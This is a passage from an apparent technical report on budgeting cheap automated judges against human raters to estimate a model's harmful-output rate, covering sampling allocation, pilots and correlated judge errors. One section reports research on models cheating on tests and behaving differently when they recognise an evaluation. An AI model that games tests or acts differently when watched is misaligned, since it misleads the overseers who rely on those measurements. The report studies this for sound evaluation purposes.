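The shared false-alarm rate cancels in the difference. With true rates of 2% and 3%, the judge in the running example flags 6.7% and 7.55% of outputs. Both figures are far too high, but their difference of 0.85 points has the right sign. Dividing it by the judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is also 0.85, gives the true difference of one point.

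When the goal is to estimate the difference between two models' rates of harmful outputs, the best split can be to spend the whole budget on the judge. With $2,500 for each model, judge grades alone estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.19 points. The standard error is 0.56 points for the mixture under Neyman's rule and 0.99 for human labels alone, both too large to reliably detect a difference of one point. The evaluator doesn't need to know the specificity itself. A rough value for sensitivity + specificity − 1 is enough, because an error in it changes the size of the estimated difference but not its sign.

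The false-alarm rate cancels only if it is equal for both models. If it were 4% for the worse model and 5% for the better one, the judge would flag 6.6% of the worse model's outputs and 6.7% of the better one's, and the ranking would be wrong. Without good evidence that the error rates match, the evaluator has to go back to the mixture and spend about 55% of the money on the model with the higher rate.

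### Is the rate below a threshold?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need confidence that its rate of harmful outputs is below some limit, rather than a precise estimate. Disease-control programs face a similar decision when they choose whether to keep giving out drugs, and they design surveys around the risk of choosing wrongly.

*Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation* (Kazienga, Coffeng and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method for intestinal worms. The surveyor tests children in several schools, counts the positives and continues mass treatment if the count reaches a cut-off. Either decision is tolerable in a "grey zone" around the prevalence threshold. The survey may lead to unnecessary treatment at most 25% of the time at the lower end of this zone, and to cutting back too early at most 5% of the time at the upper end.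 The surveyor picks the cheapest design that meets both limits.

Mass treatment for strongyloidiasis, a worm infection, should start when about 10% of schoolchildren are infected. *Target product profiles for new diagnostics to inform strongyloidiasis control programs* (Kazienga, Coffeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a grey zone of 7.5% to 12.5% around that threshold.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Children | Cut-off | Cost |
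|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baermann (stool) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 644 | 41 positives | €9,410 |
| Rapid antibody | 0.79 | 0.93 | 564 | 76 positives | €4,949 |
| Laboratory antibody (plasma) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 564 | 76 positives | €17,067 |

The cut-offs allow for false positives. With exactly 10% of children infected, the rapid test would give about 80 positives, of which 36 would be false. The cut-off is set slightly below 80 because failing to treat is the more serious mistake. Specificity also strongly affects the survey's size and cost. If poorly trained technicians lowered the Baermann test's specificity to 0.93, the survey would need 1,248 children and cost €17,625.

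Costs also depend on what the surveyor already believes. Kazienga, Levecke and colleagues (2026), in *An intuitive sampling framework for setting-specific decision-making*, use a 2% threshold and average the risks over a probability distribution for the true rate. For hookworm, with an expected rate of 1%, their recommended survey costs $2,858 and examines two smears from each of 336 children in six schools. Seven positives are enough to continue regular treatment. The risk of wrongly cutting back treatment is at most 1%, and the risk of continuing it unnecessarily is at most 20%.

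Under that distribution, the chance of a rate above 2% is only about 9% before anyone is tested. The risk that cutting back is a mistake therefore starts at 9%, and the survey has to reduce it to 1%. Allowing a risk of 2% would lower the survey's cost to $1,516, while requiring 0.5% would raise it to $4,400. If the expected rate were 1.5%, closer to the threshold, the survey would cost $7,136, and if it were 0.5%, only $1,142.

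Suppose the release threshold for a language model is a harmful-output rate of 2%. The evaluator accepts a 25% risk of blocking a model whose rate is 1% and a 5% risk of clearing one whose rate is 3%. Human raters alone can meet both limits with 303 labels, costing $1,515, if the evaluator blocks any model with five or more harmful outputs. The raters can stop at the fifth harmful output, which would take about 50 labels on average for a model with a 10% rate.

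Narrowing the grey zone to between 1.5% and 2.5% raises the requirement to about 1,100 labels, or $5,500. The judge helps most here, since by the large-sample formula the mixture under Neyman's rule needs only about $1,900. The mixture would also cut the cost for the wider zone to about $500, but raters would see only about 54 of the outputs the judge passed, and a single miss among them would add 1.7 points to the estimate. That could easily decide the result, so human labels alone are the safer choice for the wider zone.

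These counts are for outputs that each come from a different prompt. Outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, as do children from the same school. In the 2022 worm study, with a grey zone from 1% to 3%, sampling five schools required about 6,500 children in total, while sampling ten required about 1,750. When the harm rate is near a threshold, an evaluator should likewise add more prompts before adding more samples per prompt.

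### At least one harmful output in many tries

Some evaluators want the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful output in k tries, because a determined attacker can keep trying. False alarms then compound. If the judge has a specificity of 0.95 and errs independently on each output, the probability that it flags at least one of 100 harmless outputs is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

So 99.4% of perfectly safe prompts would count as failures. To keep that figure to 5%, the judge would need a specificity of 99.95%.

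Pooled disease tests avoid this problem because the laboratory tests each pool only once. In the chlamydia example, a pool of 61 uninfected people has a 4% chance of a false positive, while testing them separately would produce at least one false positive 92% of the time.

Human raters can fix this by checking the outputs the judge flags. One hundred harmless outputs produce about five flags, so a safe prompt costs $5 for the judge and about $25 for the raters. The $5,000 then covers about 166 such prompts, compared with 10 if raters labelled everything. Misses matter less here than when estimating the overall rate, because the judge only has to catch one harmful output per prompt. It would miss a prompt with a single harmful output 10% of the time, but one with three only 0.1% of the time if its misses are independent. The raters can also stop checking a prompt's flags once they confirm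 one harmful output.

An evaluator who doesn't check the outputs that the automated judge passes is estimating a lower bound on the rate of harmful outputs. If a lower bound is enough, nearly all the human labels can go to flagged outputs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this approach when measuring how often models cheat on its capability tests. Its staff repeatedly adjusted an automated monitor to reduce false positives, estimated its misses from cases they had found by hand, and reported the results as lower bounds.

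### When the test prompts are unlike real use

If the test prompts differ from those in real use, changing the split between judges and raters can't correct the resulting error. Suppose only 3% of real prompts are sensitive, rather than the 10% in the test. The true rate of harmful outputs in use is then 0.95%, but even a perfect evaluation of the test prompts would give 2%. An evaluator who knows the real mix of prompts and has a separate rate for each category can correct this by reweighting those rates to match the real mix.

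Reweighting doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes the company for saying little about the direction or size of the effect.

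*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 could therefore look much safer than it is on a test it recognizes.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

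Even a modest gap between the rate on test prompts and the rate in use can outweigh the gains from a better split. If the gap is half a percentage point, the best plan for the running example has a root mean squared error of 0.56 points. Quadrupling the budget would halve the standard error but lower this total error only to 0.52. Spending the extra money on realistic prompts would reduce the error more. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and monitoring of internal use alongside fixed test sets. Monitoring may become less dependable, though. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, some of the properties that let overseers keep track of AI systems are weakening.

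## How can the split be chosen before the judge's accuracy is known?

To divide the $5,000 well, the evaluator needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity and the harmful-output rate, but the evaluation itself is supposed to measure these. The evaluator can estimate them in a small pilot, take them from similar data, adjust the split as labels come in, or choose a split that works tolerably well whatever the values are. It helps to check first how much a wrong guess would worsen the final estimate, because the effect is often very small.

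### The price of a wrong guess

In the simpler plan, human raters label a random sample of the outputs that the judge has graded. Suppose the evaluator guesses K (the squared correlation between judge verdicts and human labels), uses the guess to decide how many grades and labels to buy, and then computes the estimate from the data as usual. The true K is 0.23.

| Guessed K | Judge grades | Human labels | Standard error | Extra variance |
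|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,243 | 978 | 0.42 points | 4% |
| 0.23 | 5,134 | 949 | 0.41 points | none |
| 0.50 | 9,091 | 909 | 0.41 points | 2% |
| 0.68 | 12,723 | 873 | 0.42 points | 5% |
| 0.90 | 23,077 | 769 | 0.45 points | 18% |

An evaluator who copied K from Lin and colleagues' check, where 37% of the outputs were harmful, would guess 0.68. Even that mistake adds only 5% to the variance. A guess of 0.90 makes the mixture slightly worse than human labels alone.

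If the labelled share is wrong by a factor g in either direction, the variance rises by the fraction

√(K × (1 − K) × j/h) × (g + 1/g − 2) / (√(1 − K) + √(K × j/h))²

where j and h are again the prices of a judge grade and a human label. In the running example, a factor of two costs 2.4% and a factor of three costs 6.5%. At these prices, an evaluator with no idea of K could simply label 17% of the outputs, which is within 2.5% of the best possible variance for any K from 0.05 to 0.5. The split matters more with a better judge. If the specificity were 0.995, a factor of three would cost 15%.

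A wrong K does far more damage to the evaluator's forecast of the study's precision. An evaluator who assumed a K of 0.68 would expect a standard error of 0.29 points but get 0.42. With Kim's sample sizes, 65 human labels and 2,000 judge grades are as precise as 200 human labels alone if K is 0.70, but only as precise as 126 if K is 0.50.

The better plan, which labels flagged outputs more often than passed ones, requires a second guess, about how to divide the labels. Under Neyman's rule, the flagged group's labels are proportional to √(hits × false alarms), with each count expressed as a share of all outputs, and the passed group's to √(misses × correct passes). Dividing one by the other gives

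flagged labels / passed labels = √[sensitivity × (1 − specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) × specificity)]

The best share of labels to give flagged outputs does not depend on the harmful-output rate. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, that share is 41% whether the rate is 0.5% or 10%, as long as there are enough flagged outputs to label. The rate still affects how many judge grades to buy, but guessing any rate in that range would raise the variance by less than 5%, so not knowing the rate in advance does little harm.

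The judge's sensitivity is harder to guess safely. An evaluator who planned for a sensitivity of 0.70 would get a standard error of 0.27 points instead of 0.25, and one who planned for 0.99 would get 0.30. Overestimating sensitivity is the worse mistake here because it leaves too few labels for finding the harmful outputs that the judge passed.

### What a pilot can find

A pilot of 200 random labels costs $1,000, a fifth of the budget, and contains about four harmful outputs. A judge with 90% sensitivity will catch all four about two thirds of the time, and the evaluator will then estimate its sensitivity at 100%. About 2% of pilots will contain no harmful outputs.

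Lee and colleagues propose a pilot with ten outputs of each true class. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect ten harmful and ten harmless outputs and compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels.
2. Estimate sensitivity and specificity, adding one to each count of correct verdicts and two to each total so that neither estimate can be exactly 0 or 1.
3. Put the ratio of the two error rates into their allocation rule, which says how many harmless labels to collect for each harmful one.
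4. Collect the remaining labels in that proportion, keeping at least ten of each class.

In simulations with 200 labels and a judge whose true error rates were 10% and 30%, the algorithm gave shorter confidence intervals than collecting equal numbers of each class. But it counts only the labels that the evaluator keeps, not those discarded while searching for harmful outputs. When 2% of outputs are harmful, finding ten takes about 500 random labels, or $2,500, and about one time in nine it takes more than 700. The later steps are even less realistic. If the judge gets all 20 pilot outputs right, both accuracy estimates are 11/12, and the rule recommends about 14 harmless labels per harmful one. A set of 900 labels would then need 60 harmful outputs, and finding those at random would take about 3,000 labels.

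Flagged outputs are a much cheaper source of harmful examples. Since 27% of them are harmful, raters would find ten harmful outputs among about 37 flagged ones, at a total cost of about $215 including the judge's fees. But the judge would have flagged all ten, so the estimated sensitivity would be 11/12, or 0.92, even if the judge missed half of all harmful outputs. If the ten harmless outputs also came from the flagged group, they would all be false alarms and the estimated specificity would be 1/12. The two estimates would then add up to 1, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by zero.

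Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the labelled set as elsewhere, and choosing outputs by the judge's verdicts breaks that assumption. It doesn't affect the harmful share within the flagged group, though, so the evaluator can still use these labels in an estimate that weights the flagged and passed groups by their sizes. Estimating the judge's sensitivity still requires labels on passed outputs, and a small pilot will include few harmful ones.

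A random pilot also wastes little of the budget. The best plan for the running example includes 373 labels on flagged outputs and 543 on passed ones. A pilot of 500 random labels would contain about 33 on flagged outputs and 467 on passed ones, all of which the plan needs anyway. If the evaluator keeps the pilot labels and adds the rest of the plan, even a pilot that uses half the money barely reduces precision.

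Reacting too strongly to the pilot's results can bias the estimate of missed harm. Suppose an evaluator labels 200 random outputs, including 187 that the judge passed. If none of the 187 is harmful, they spend the rest of the budget on flagged outputs; otherwise they label more passed outputs, to reach a total of 543. Two thirds of pilots will contain no missed harm, and in those runs the estimate stays at zero. In the other third, the pilot finds an unusually large amount, and the extra labels usually lower the estimate. Averaged over all runs, the estimate would be 0.11 points instead of the true 0.20. Fixing a minimum number of passed outputs to label in advance reduces this bias, and fixing the exact number removes it.

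A simulated example in *Cost estimates available*, a tutorial for the GLIDE software library, shows that a rough pilot can work well for setting the split. The task is to measure how often an assistant makes things up, with a budget of $6,000, judge grades at $0.05 and human labels at $10. The first 150 conversations go to both graders, which costs $1,507.50, about a quarter of the budget. By chance, 14.7% of them contain a fabrication, compared with a true rate of 10%. The software calculates from this pilot that 9.3% of the remaining conversations should go to humans. The same formula gives 8.9% when it uses the true rate and the true correlation, so the pilot's error hardly changed the split.

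*Metric Match* (2026) offers a way to make pilots smaller by using synthetic labels to choose a representative subset of outputs for human annotation. On average, it needs 32.5% fewer annotations to estimate a judge's reliability to a given accuracy. Most of its tests concern correlation-based measures, which suits an evaluator who wants to know K. But the chosen outputs are no longer a random sample, so the evaluator couldn't simply add their labels to the final estimate. A random pilot adds nearly nothing to the total cost because its labels can be reused in that estimate, so a smaller pilot whose labels must be discarded may not save money.

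### Borrowing numbers from similar data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both borrowing and pilots on real data. Their first task was to estimate how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, using 1,073 comparisons. Both raters were language models. The expensive one was a majority vote over ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict those votes. The team took every number the plan required from comparisons between other pairs of models.

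With these borrowed numbers, the plan that adapts to each comparison's difficulty reached a typical error (root mean squared error) of 5 percentage points for about 40% of what the expensive rater alone would have cost. A second version of the task included only the quarter of comparisons about which the cheap rater was most certain and the quarter about which it was least certain. In that version, the plan cost about 50% as much as the expensive rater alone, and adapting to difficulty had a clearer advantage over labelling a fixed share.

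In the experiments without similar data, the first 200 items went to the expensive rater, and everything was estimated from those labels. These experiments used Chatbot Arena and attributed question answering, where human labels record whether an answer is both correct and supported by the document it cites. The mixtures still beat the expensive rater alone, but by less, partly because every method kept the 200 labels, which had already removed much of the error. For a win rate, 200 labels give a standard error of at most 3.5 points, so a pilot of this size would beat the 5-point error in the first experiment before the main study began.

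Angelopoulos and colleagues combine the pilot and main-study estimates by weighting each by the inverse of its variance, which they also estimate from the pilot. They describe the result as unbiased, but this is exactly true only if the weights don't depend on the pilot's labels. The method can also fail when harm is rare, because a pilot with no harmful outputs has an estimated variance of zero. Fixing the weights beforehand avoids both problems.

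They also compared their plans with an "oracle" that knows the cheap rater's actual error on every item, and the oracle often did much better. Some of that gap could close if judges' stated uncertainty better predicted their errors. On the question-answering data, for instance, adapting to the cheap rater's stated uncertainty was barely better than labelling a fixed share of items.

For harmful outputs, the evaluator should take a judge's sensitivity and specificity from an earlier study and recalculate K for the new rate. Before paying for any labels, they can check these values against the judge's own verdicts. If the judge flags 6.7% of outputs, its specificity must be at least 93.3%, assuming it flags harmful outputs at least as often as harmless ones. This rules out a specificity of 86%, the value for Lin and colleagues' judge. The flagged rate does not provide a similar check on sensitivity.

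Borrowed error rates can also serve as limits instead of exact values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum-likelihood estimation to find the harmful-output rate that best fits the data while keeping the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates within bounds.

### Adjusting the split during the run

Human labels usually arrive in batches, so the evaluator can use the early ones to decide where to assign the later ones. Ye, Lyu and Tao's *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies this approach for a company that wants to estimate many averages at once and doesn't know which ones its language model is reliable on.

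The difficulty of a task is the variance left in the human answers after making the best use of the model's predictions. For yes/no labels, this is rate × (1 − rate) × (1 − K). If a task has difficulty A and n labels, its estimate has variance A/n when predictions are free, and one more label reduces the variance by about A/n². If the company knew each task's difficulty, it could reach the split given by Neyman's rule by always buying the next label where this reduction, multiplied by the task's importance and divided by the label's price, is largest.

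Since the difficulties are unknown, the obvious approach is to plug in the current estimates. It fails badly. If a hard task's first few answers happen to agree with the predictions, it looks easy, gets no more labels and never has a chance to look hard again. Ye and colleagues instead rank the tasks by

importance × (√estimated difficulty + margin)² / (price × n²)

where the margin reflects how uncertain the estimated difficulty is and shrinks as labels accumulate. Statisticians call this an upper-confidence-bound policy, because it treats each task as about as difficult as it could plausibly be. A task with few labels has a wide margin, so it keeps getting checked until the evidence that it is easy becomes strong.

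The policy was tested on 68 survey questions that more than 2,000 Americans had answered. GPT-4o predicted each person's answers from a profile, and for 38% of the questions its predictions didn't help. The table shows how much larger the total variance was than it would have been with perfect knowledge of the difficulties. The pilot in the last row collects a few initial labels per question, next spends 30% of the budget on equal numbers of labels for each question, and then commits to a split.

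| Human answers bought | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-confidence-bound policy | 5.5% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Equal numbers for every question | 11.8% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Pilot, then a fixed split | 21.1% | 19.7% | 9.9% |

With 1,000 answers, using the current estimates without a margin gave a variance 128% above the ideal. The pilot did worse than using equal numbers at most budgets, because about six answers per question are too few to measure difficulty. It needed at least 40% of the budget to do as well.

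The policy's gains depend on how much the tasks differ. When Ye and colleagues rescaled the data so that all questions were equally hard, equal numbers of labels were ideal and their policy did 1.9% worse. They recommend the policy when there are at least about ten tasks, each with about ten or more labels.

An evaluator measuring separate rates for many kinds of harm has a similar problem, but ten labels per category won't be enough. In a category where 0.5% of outputs are harmful, the first ten labels are all harmless 95% of the time, which makes the estimated difficulty zero. Even the easiest survey question had a difficulty of 0.024, which is more than the entire variance of human labels at a 2% harmful-output rate. For the first few hundred labels, the policy would therefore allocate mostly according to its uncertainty margins and behave much like equal allocation.

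Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give a simpler check that an evaluator can make partway through a study. At the best split, where an extra dollar does equal good on either grader, the part of the variance that shrinks with more labels matches their part of the spending:

labels' share of the variance = labels' share of the spending

In the running example, labels account for 95% of both the spending and the variance. If the evaluator had split the money evenly, labels would have accounted for 50% of the spending but 99.7% of the variance, which would clearly show that the study needed more labels. The evaluator can estimate the variance shares from the data collected so far, without calculating K or relying on a guess about the judge.

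Landesberg and Narayan applied the rule to their own benchmark and found that they had bought too few labels. GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, about 16 times as expensive, stood in for the human rater. When they labelled 5% of 1,000 prompts, the labels accounted for about 90% of the variance but only about 44% of the spending. Under the rule, the best share to label was about 17%. By their formula, labelling 5% gave about a third more variance than the best split at the same cost. They defend 5% as a deliberate choice to save money, since it was enough to rank most pairs of systems correctly.

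### Planning for bad guesses

The remaining option is to choose a plan that stays acceptable when the guesses are wrong. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, start with two sets of labelling probabilities. One is uniform, and the other favors items on which the model seems likely to be wrong. They then mix the two:

mixed probability = (1 − ρ) × targeted probability + ρ × uniform probability

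Every mix uses the same number of labels on average. With ρ = 0 the evaluator relies entirely on the model's uncertainty scores, and with ρ = 1 the evaluator ignores them. Li and colleagues prove that if the evaluator can estimate the best ρ accurately, the resulting estimate is at least as precise in large samples as one made at either extreme.

Estimating ρ requires estimating the model's error on each item, and those estimates may be wrong. The method therefore adds a worst-case step, similar in spirit to the Karnataka design. The evaluator sets a limit on how much the estimated errors could change in total, then picks the ρ that gives the lowest variance under the most damaging change within that limit. The larger the allowed change, the closer the plan moves to uniform labelling.

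One test of the robust mix of targeted and uniform labelling used a post-election survey by the Pew Research Center to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate, with a prediction model deliberately trained on little data. Targeted labelling was less precise than uniform labelling, because the model's poor uncertainty scores had given some people very small chances of selection. The robust mix was more precise than either method.

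A fixed mix also works well in the running example, where the evaluator believes that one in 10,000 passed outputs is harmful but the true rate is about one in 470. Their plan has 853 labels, only about 200 of them on passed outputs, and a standard error of 0.33 points. Uniform labelling with the same numbers of grades and labels gives 0.43. Setting ρ to one half moves about 300 labels from flagged to passed outputs and lowers the standard error to 0.26. If the evaluator's belief had been right, the same setting would have raised the standard error from 0.14 to 0.17.

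## What if grading errors are not independent?

Every plan so far treats grading errors as independent. In practice, two judges can make the same mistake, a human rater can copy the judge's mistake, and grading errors can cluster among outputs from the same prompt. If judges share mistakes or errors cluster, randomly chosen human labels still keep the estimate unbiased, but it is less precise than the formulas predict. If raters copy the judge's mistakes, the estimate is biased.

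### Two judges that share mistakes

Suppose the evaluator adds a second judge with the same price and error rates as the first, and trusts a flag only when both judges raise it. If the judges are conditionally independent, the evaluator can multiply their error probabilities, as the Karnataka team did with its tests. Each judge flags 5% of harmless outputs, so both flag 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If their errors have correlation ρ instead, the share becomes

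both flag a harmless output = 0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95

With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 2.6%, ten times as high. The table assumes that 2% of outputs are actually harmful and that the judges' misses have the same correlation.

| Error correlation | Harmless outputs both flag | Double flags that are right | Rate reported if the evaluator assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 87% | 2.0% |
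| 0.2 | 1.2% | 58% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 40% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 27% | 8.0% |

For the last column, the evaluator treats a double flag as a single test with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.9975, then applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. At a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate is two and a half times the true rate.

The evaluator can look for correlated errors without human labels by counting the outputs that both judges flag. If the judges' individual error rates are right, a flagged rate of 6.7% implies a true rate of 2%. Two judges with independent errors would then both flag about 19 outputs in 1,000, compared with about 43 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. But wrong error rates could also explain an excess of double flags, and the evaluator still needs human labels to determine how many of those outputs are harmful.

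If a plan includes human labels, mistakes that the judges share don't bias the estimate, because raters measure the harmful share separately among outputs with two flags, one flag and none. Shared mistakes do make the second judge less useful. The next table again assumes a budget of $5,000, with both judges grading every output at $0.05 each. K is now the share of the variation in human labels that the pattern of flags can predict.

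| Judges | K | Standard error, random labels | Standard error, Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.23 | 0.41 points | 0.25 points |
| Two, independent errors | 0.70 | 0.29 points | 0.17 points |
| Two, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 points | 0.23 points |
| Original plus a weaker judge, errors correlated at 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.38 points | 0.23 points |

The weaker judge in the last row catches only 80% of harmful outputs and flags 15% of harmless ones. It is still at least as useful as a second judge that is as accurate as the first but repeats half its mistakes.

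### How often language models err together

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that judges may share training data, architecture and prompt templates, which is reason to doubt that their errors are independent given the true label. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports this doubt with a comparison of 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

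Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated judges' errors were when picking the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models. Among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56 on a general benchmark and 0.60 on a set of safety comparisons. These three judges were right about 92% of the time on the benchmark and 71% of the time on the safety comparisons. The 0.5 in the example is therefore plausible for strong judges, although picking the better response is a different task from labelling one output as harmful. An evaluator measuring rare harm also needs to know how often judges share false alarms, which an average over all errors doesn't show.

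A common summary is the effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

As the number of judges grows, the number of independent judges they are equivalent to approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the truth. Their average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy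 and what independent judges would have achieved.

Some of this dependence could come from hard questions that confuse everyone. Kohli controlled for difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap in the main experiment.

Adding a new prompt for the same model provides less independent information than adding a new model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations provided only as much information as 2.6 independent judges. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found the lowest correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open ones, which is the reason for the last row of the table above. They also warn that an average can hide a cluster of judges that make errors on the same cases. In their general benchmark,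 removing one such cluster corrected 104 of the 319 cases in which the majority was wrong.

Majority voting is a poor way to use correlated judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if models' errors have one common cause, adding more models cannot reduce a majority vote's error rate below a certain minimum. Under the paper's statistical model, a majority vote of infinitely many judges, each with a specificity of 0.95, would still flag about 1% of harmless outputs at an error correlation of 0.2, and about 3.5% at 0.5.

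A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it grades, in which case it will mark the model's wrong answers correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges graded other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The paper measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answer, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its family correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate. Using a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

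### Asking the same judge again

Epidemiologists have a design that uses a cheap test twice and no accurate test at all. Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*, apply an imperfect test to everyone and then repeat it on some or all of them. In the simplest version the test's sensitivity and specificity are equal, so call both s. Two results for the same person disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and the probability of that is 2s(1 − s), whatever the person's true state. Solving for s gives

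2s − 1 = √(1 − 2 × disagreement rate)

and the surveyor can then put s into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Reclassification can give a much more precise estimate for the same budget. In one of their examples, 1% of people have a disease, the cheap test costs $1 with s = 0.95, and a perfect test costs $100. With $10,000, two-phase sampling covers about 800 people, while reclassification tests 5,000 people twice and has a standard error 2.78 times smaller.

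In the running example, $5,000 would pay for grading 50,000 outputs twice. If repeat errors were independent, the two verdicts would disagree on 9.7% of outputs. The estimate would be 1.8%, slightly below 2% because the judge's sensitivity and specificity aren't equal. Its standard error would be 0.07 points, far smaller than under any plan with human labels.

A language model that misreads an output once will probably misread it again. If repeat errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate rises to 4.4%, and at 0.9 it is 6.3%. A judge that never changed its verdict would appear to make no errors, and the evaluator would report the uncorrected 6.7%. Bekmetjev and colleagues call independence "crucial to [the method's] utility" and suggest uses such as genotyping, where errors do seem to be independent.

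*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) shows that a judge can be consistent but wrong. Three prompt variants of one judge all agreed on 75.1% of labels describing how a model had responded. The final labels matched a human rater's on 35 of the 38 responses the rater classed as compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 the rater classed as safe help.

Asking the judge about the same output repeatedly shows how often it would flag that output. This removes the randomness in its verdicts, but if it would flag a harmless output nine times in ten, asking again doesn't correct the mistake. Two recent methods for spending a budget on repeated questions assume that the judge has no such consistent error. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) describes a method that asks more often about outputs whose scores vary more, and needs almost half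 as many questions as the closest practical alternative for the same worst-case error. The method assumes that the judge's noise averages to zero, so in practice it estimates the judge's own mean score.

In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) extend the problem to several judges with different prices, assuming that all are independent and right on average. Under those assumptions, the best plan is to send each output to the single judge with the lowest product of price and variance. A cheap judge that nearly always gives the same wrong score has almost no variance, so following this plan would mean choosing it. Lee, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that bias and dependence can matter in practice.

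Having the judge grade each output more than once helps little, even when human labels correct its bias. If the judge in the running example grades every output twice and its repeat errors have a correlation of 0.9, K rises only from 0.23 to 0.24. That gain is too small to justify the second fee, so the standard error with random labels rises from 0.41 to 0.42 points.

### Dividing the budget among combinations of graders

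An evaluator with several judges has to decide which combination of judges and raters will grade each output. This is the same as the Karnataka problem, except that the relationships between the graders' errors are unknown. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) solves it with MultiPPI, a method that measures these relationships instead of assuming the errors are independent.

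If wₜ outputs go to combination t, the smallest possible variance for a given plan is

variance = uᵀ (Σ wₜ Sₜ⁻¹)⁻¹ u

This formula has the same form as the one for the disease survey. The vector u is now (1, 0, …, 0) because the evaluator wants only the average human label. Sₜ is the covariance matrix of the graders in combination t, which shows how much each grader's grades vary and how much they vary together. The inverse of Sₜ replaces the survey's information matrix. With one judge, the formula reduces to the two-phase variance from earlier.

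The method has three steps:

1. Send an initial set of outputs to every grader, human and automated, and estimate the covariances.
2. Have a computer find the number of outputs for each combination, and the weight on each grader's average, that minimize the variance within the budget.
3. Buy those grades and add up the weighted averages, including the initial set.

Each judge's weights must sum to zero across the combinations, and the human weights must sum to one. If a judge scores everything too high, the excess therefore cancels out. Wrong covariances make the plan less efficient but don't bias the estimate, except for a small bias when the same labels are used to choose the weights and compute the result.

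Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested MultiPPI on three tasks with 250 labelled examples each, and it had a lower mean squared error than every alternative at every budget. To estimate how often people preferred one chatbot to another, MultiPPI relied on the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash at small budgets and added Gemini 2.5 Pro as the budget grew. Pro was never worth using alone, because it cost more than Flash and its verdicts were no more closely correlated with human votes. In the task of finding errors in mathematical proofs, letting the judge reason for longer raised its correlation with the correct labels but didn't generally reduce its bias.

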